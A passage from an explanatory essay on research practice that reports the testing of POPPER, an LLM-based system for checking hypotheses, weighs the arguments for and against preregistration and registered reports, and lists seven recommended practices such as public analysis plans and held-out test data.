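They tested POPPER on three sets of hypotheses. To measure false alarms, they shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. POPPER wrongly accepted 8 to 10 per cent of these cases, close to the target, and correctly accepted 58 to 64 per cent of the true hypotheses. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, wrongly accepted 17 to 31 per cent of the shuffled cases. On one set, nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians had error rates similar to POPPER's but took 9.7 times as long. Nine people are too few to rule out a real difference in accuracy.

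The guarantee depends on an auxiliary assumption that if the main hypothesis is false, each test should find nothing. In the example, ZAP70 could be active in the same tissues as the other genes because immune cells use them all, without regulating any of them. Shuffling the data removes misleading correlations like this, so false alarms could be more common in real data than in the trial. A second language model screens out irrelevant tests, and without it false alarms rose to 34 per cent on one set. But it approved 85 per cent of a sample of tests, while human raters approved 77 per cent. The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long out of date. A weaker model in the same study wrongly accepted 78 per cent of the false hypotheses in one set, so the error rate depends heavily on the choice of model.

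The POPPER system tries to refute the claim that there is no relationship, and counts success as support for the scientist's hypothesis, whereas Popper wanted scientists to try to refute the hypothesis itself. The system can leave a hypothesis unsupported but has no way to reject it. When the proteins in the example showed no sign of binding, for instance, the running total only halved.

### Leaving room for exploration

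Some psychologists object that preregistration leaves no room for unexpected discoveries and produces dull papers. The objection has some force in laboratory science. More than half of the results in the laboratories Dunbar studied were not what the scientists had predicted, and it would have been foolish to ignore those results just because they were unplanned. Karl and colleagues think preregistration has not caught on in machine learning partly because machine learning researchers need to change direction quickly.

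Defenders reply that the rules forbid only presenting exploration as a test. Researchers can add analyses they thought of later to a registered report, as long as they keep them separate from the planned ones. The restrictions also did not seem to put preregistered papers in psychology at a disadvantage. Van den Akker and colleagues found that these papers took no longer to review than others and received slightly more citations, an average of 18 compared with 15.

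This answers the complaint about forbidden discoveries better than the complaint about added work. Planning and review take time, and researchers need an editor's approval for even small changes to a registered report. A team that is still learning what its instrument can measure has no definite prediction to register. The Cogitate consortium handled this by using a third of its scanner data to develop its analyses and the rest to test them. It did not divide the electrode data, because suitable patients were too rare.

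Strict rules can also make a theory too easy to reject. As the Bayesian calculations about chlorine showed, a failed prediction counts heavily against a theory only if the auxiliary assumptions are secure. Preregistering a test with an unreliable instrument does not make the instrument more reliable. The strictest rules therefore make sense for claims that other people are about to rely on, with more freedom for researchers to explore before that.

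### Practices worth adopting

The evidence is good enough to recommend a few practices, though not to say how much each would improve research.

1. Name the main outcome and analysis in public before seeing the results, and have a reviewer compare the plan with the finished paper. The heart trials suggest how much freedom researchers have without a plan, and the retraction of Protzko and colleagues' paper shows why someone needs to check it.

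2. Submit a study as a registered report if its purpose is to settle a claim. The gap between 96 and 44 per cent is too large to ignore, even if the choice of hypotheses explains part of it.

3. Include a check that would reveal a faulty method. Cogitate's missing second burst was informative because the same electrodes and analysis had detected other responses.

4. Set some data aside for the final test when there is enough to divide. This allows researchers to explore without testing an idea on the data that suggested it. The case for this rests more on logic than on trials.

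5. Before a test between rival theories, ask each side to write down which claim it would abandon if its prediction failed, and agree on how to combine mixed results. Cogitate did neither fully, and both theories survived with their cores intact. Nobody has yet shown that such an agreement would change more minds.

6. When running many tests, use a rule that allows for repeated attempts. POPPER's false alarms stayed near 10 per cent, while Fisher's method let them reach 31 per cent on the same kind of problem.

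7. Publish fair comparisons that a new method loses, and link critiques to the papers they criticise. The audits of machine learning give good reason to try this, but so far only anecdotes suggest that a separate conference track would help, so a conference that creates one should measure the results.
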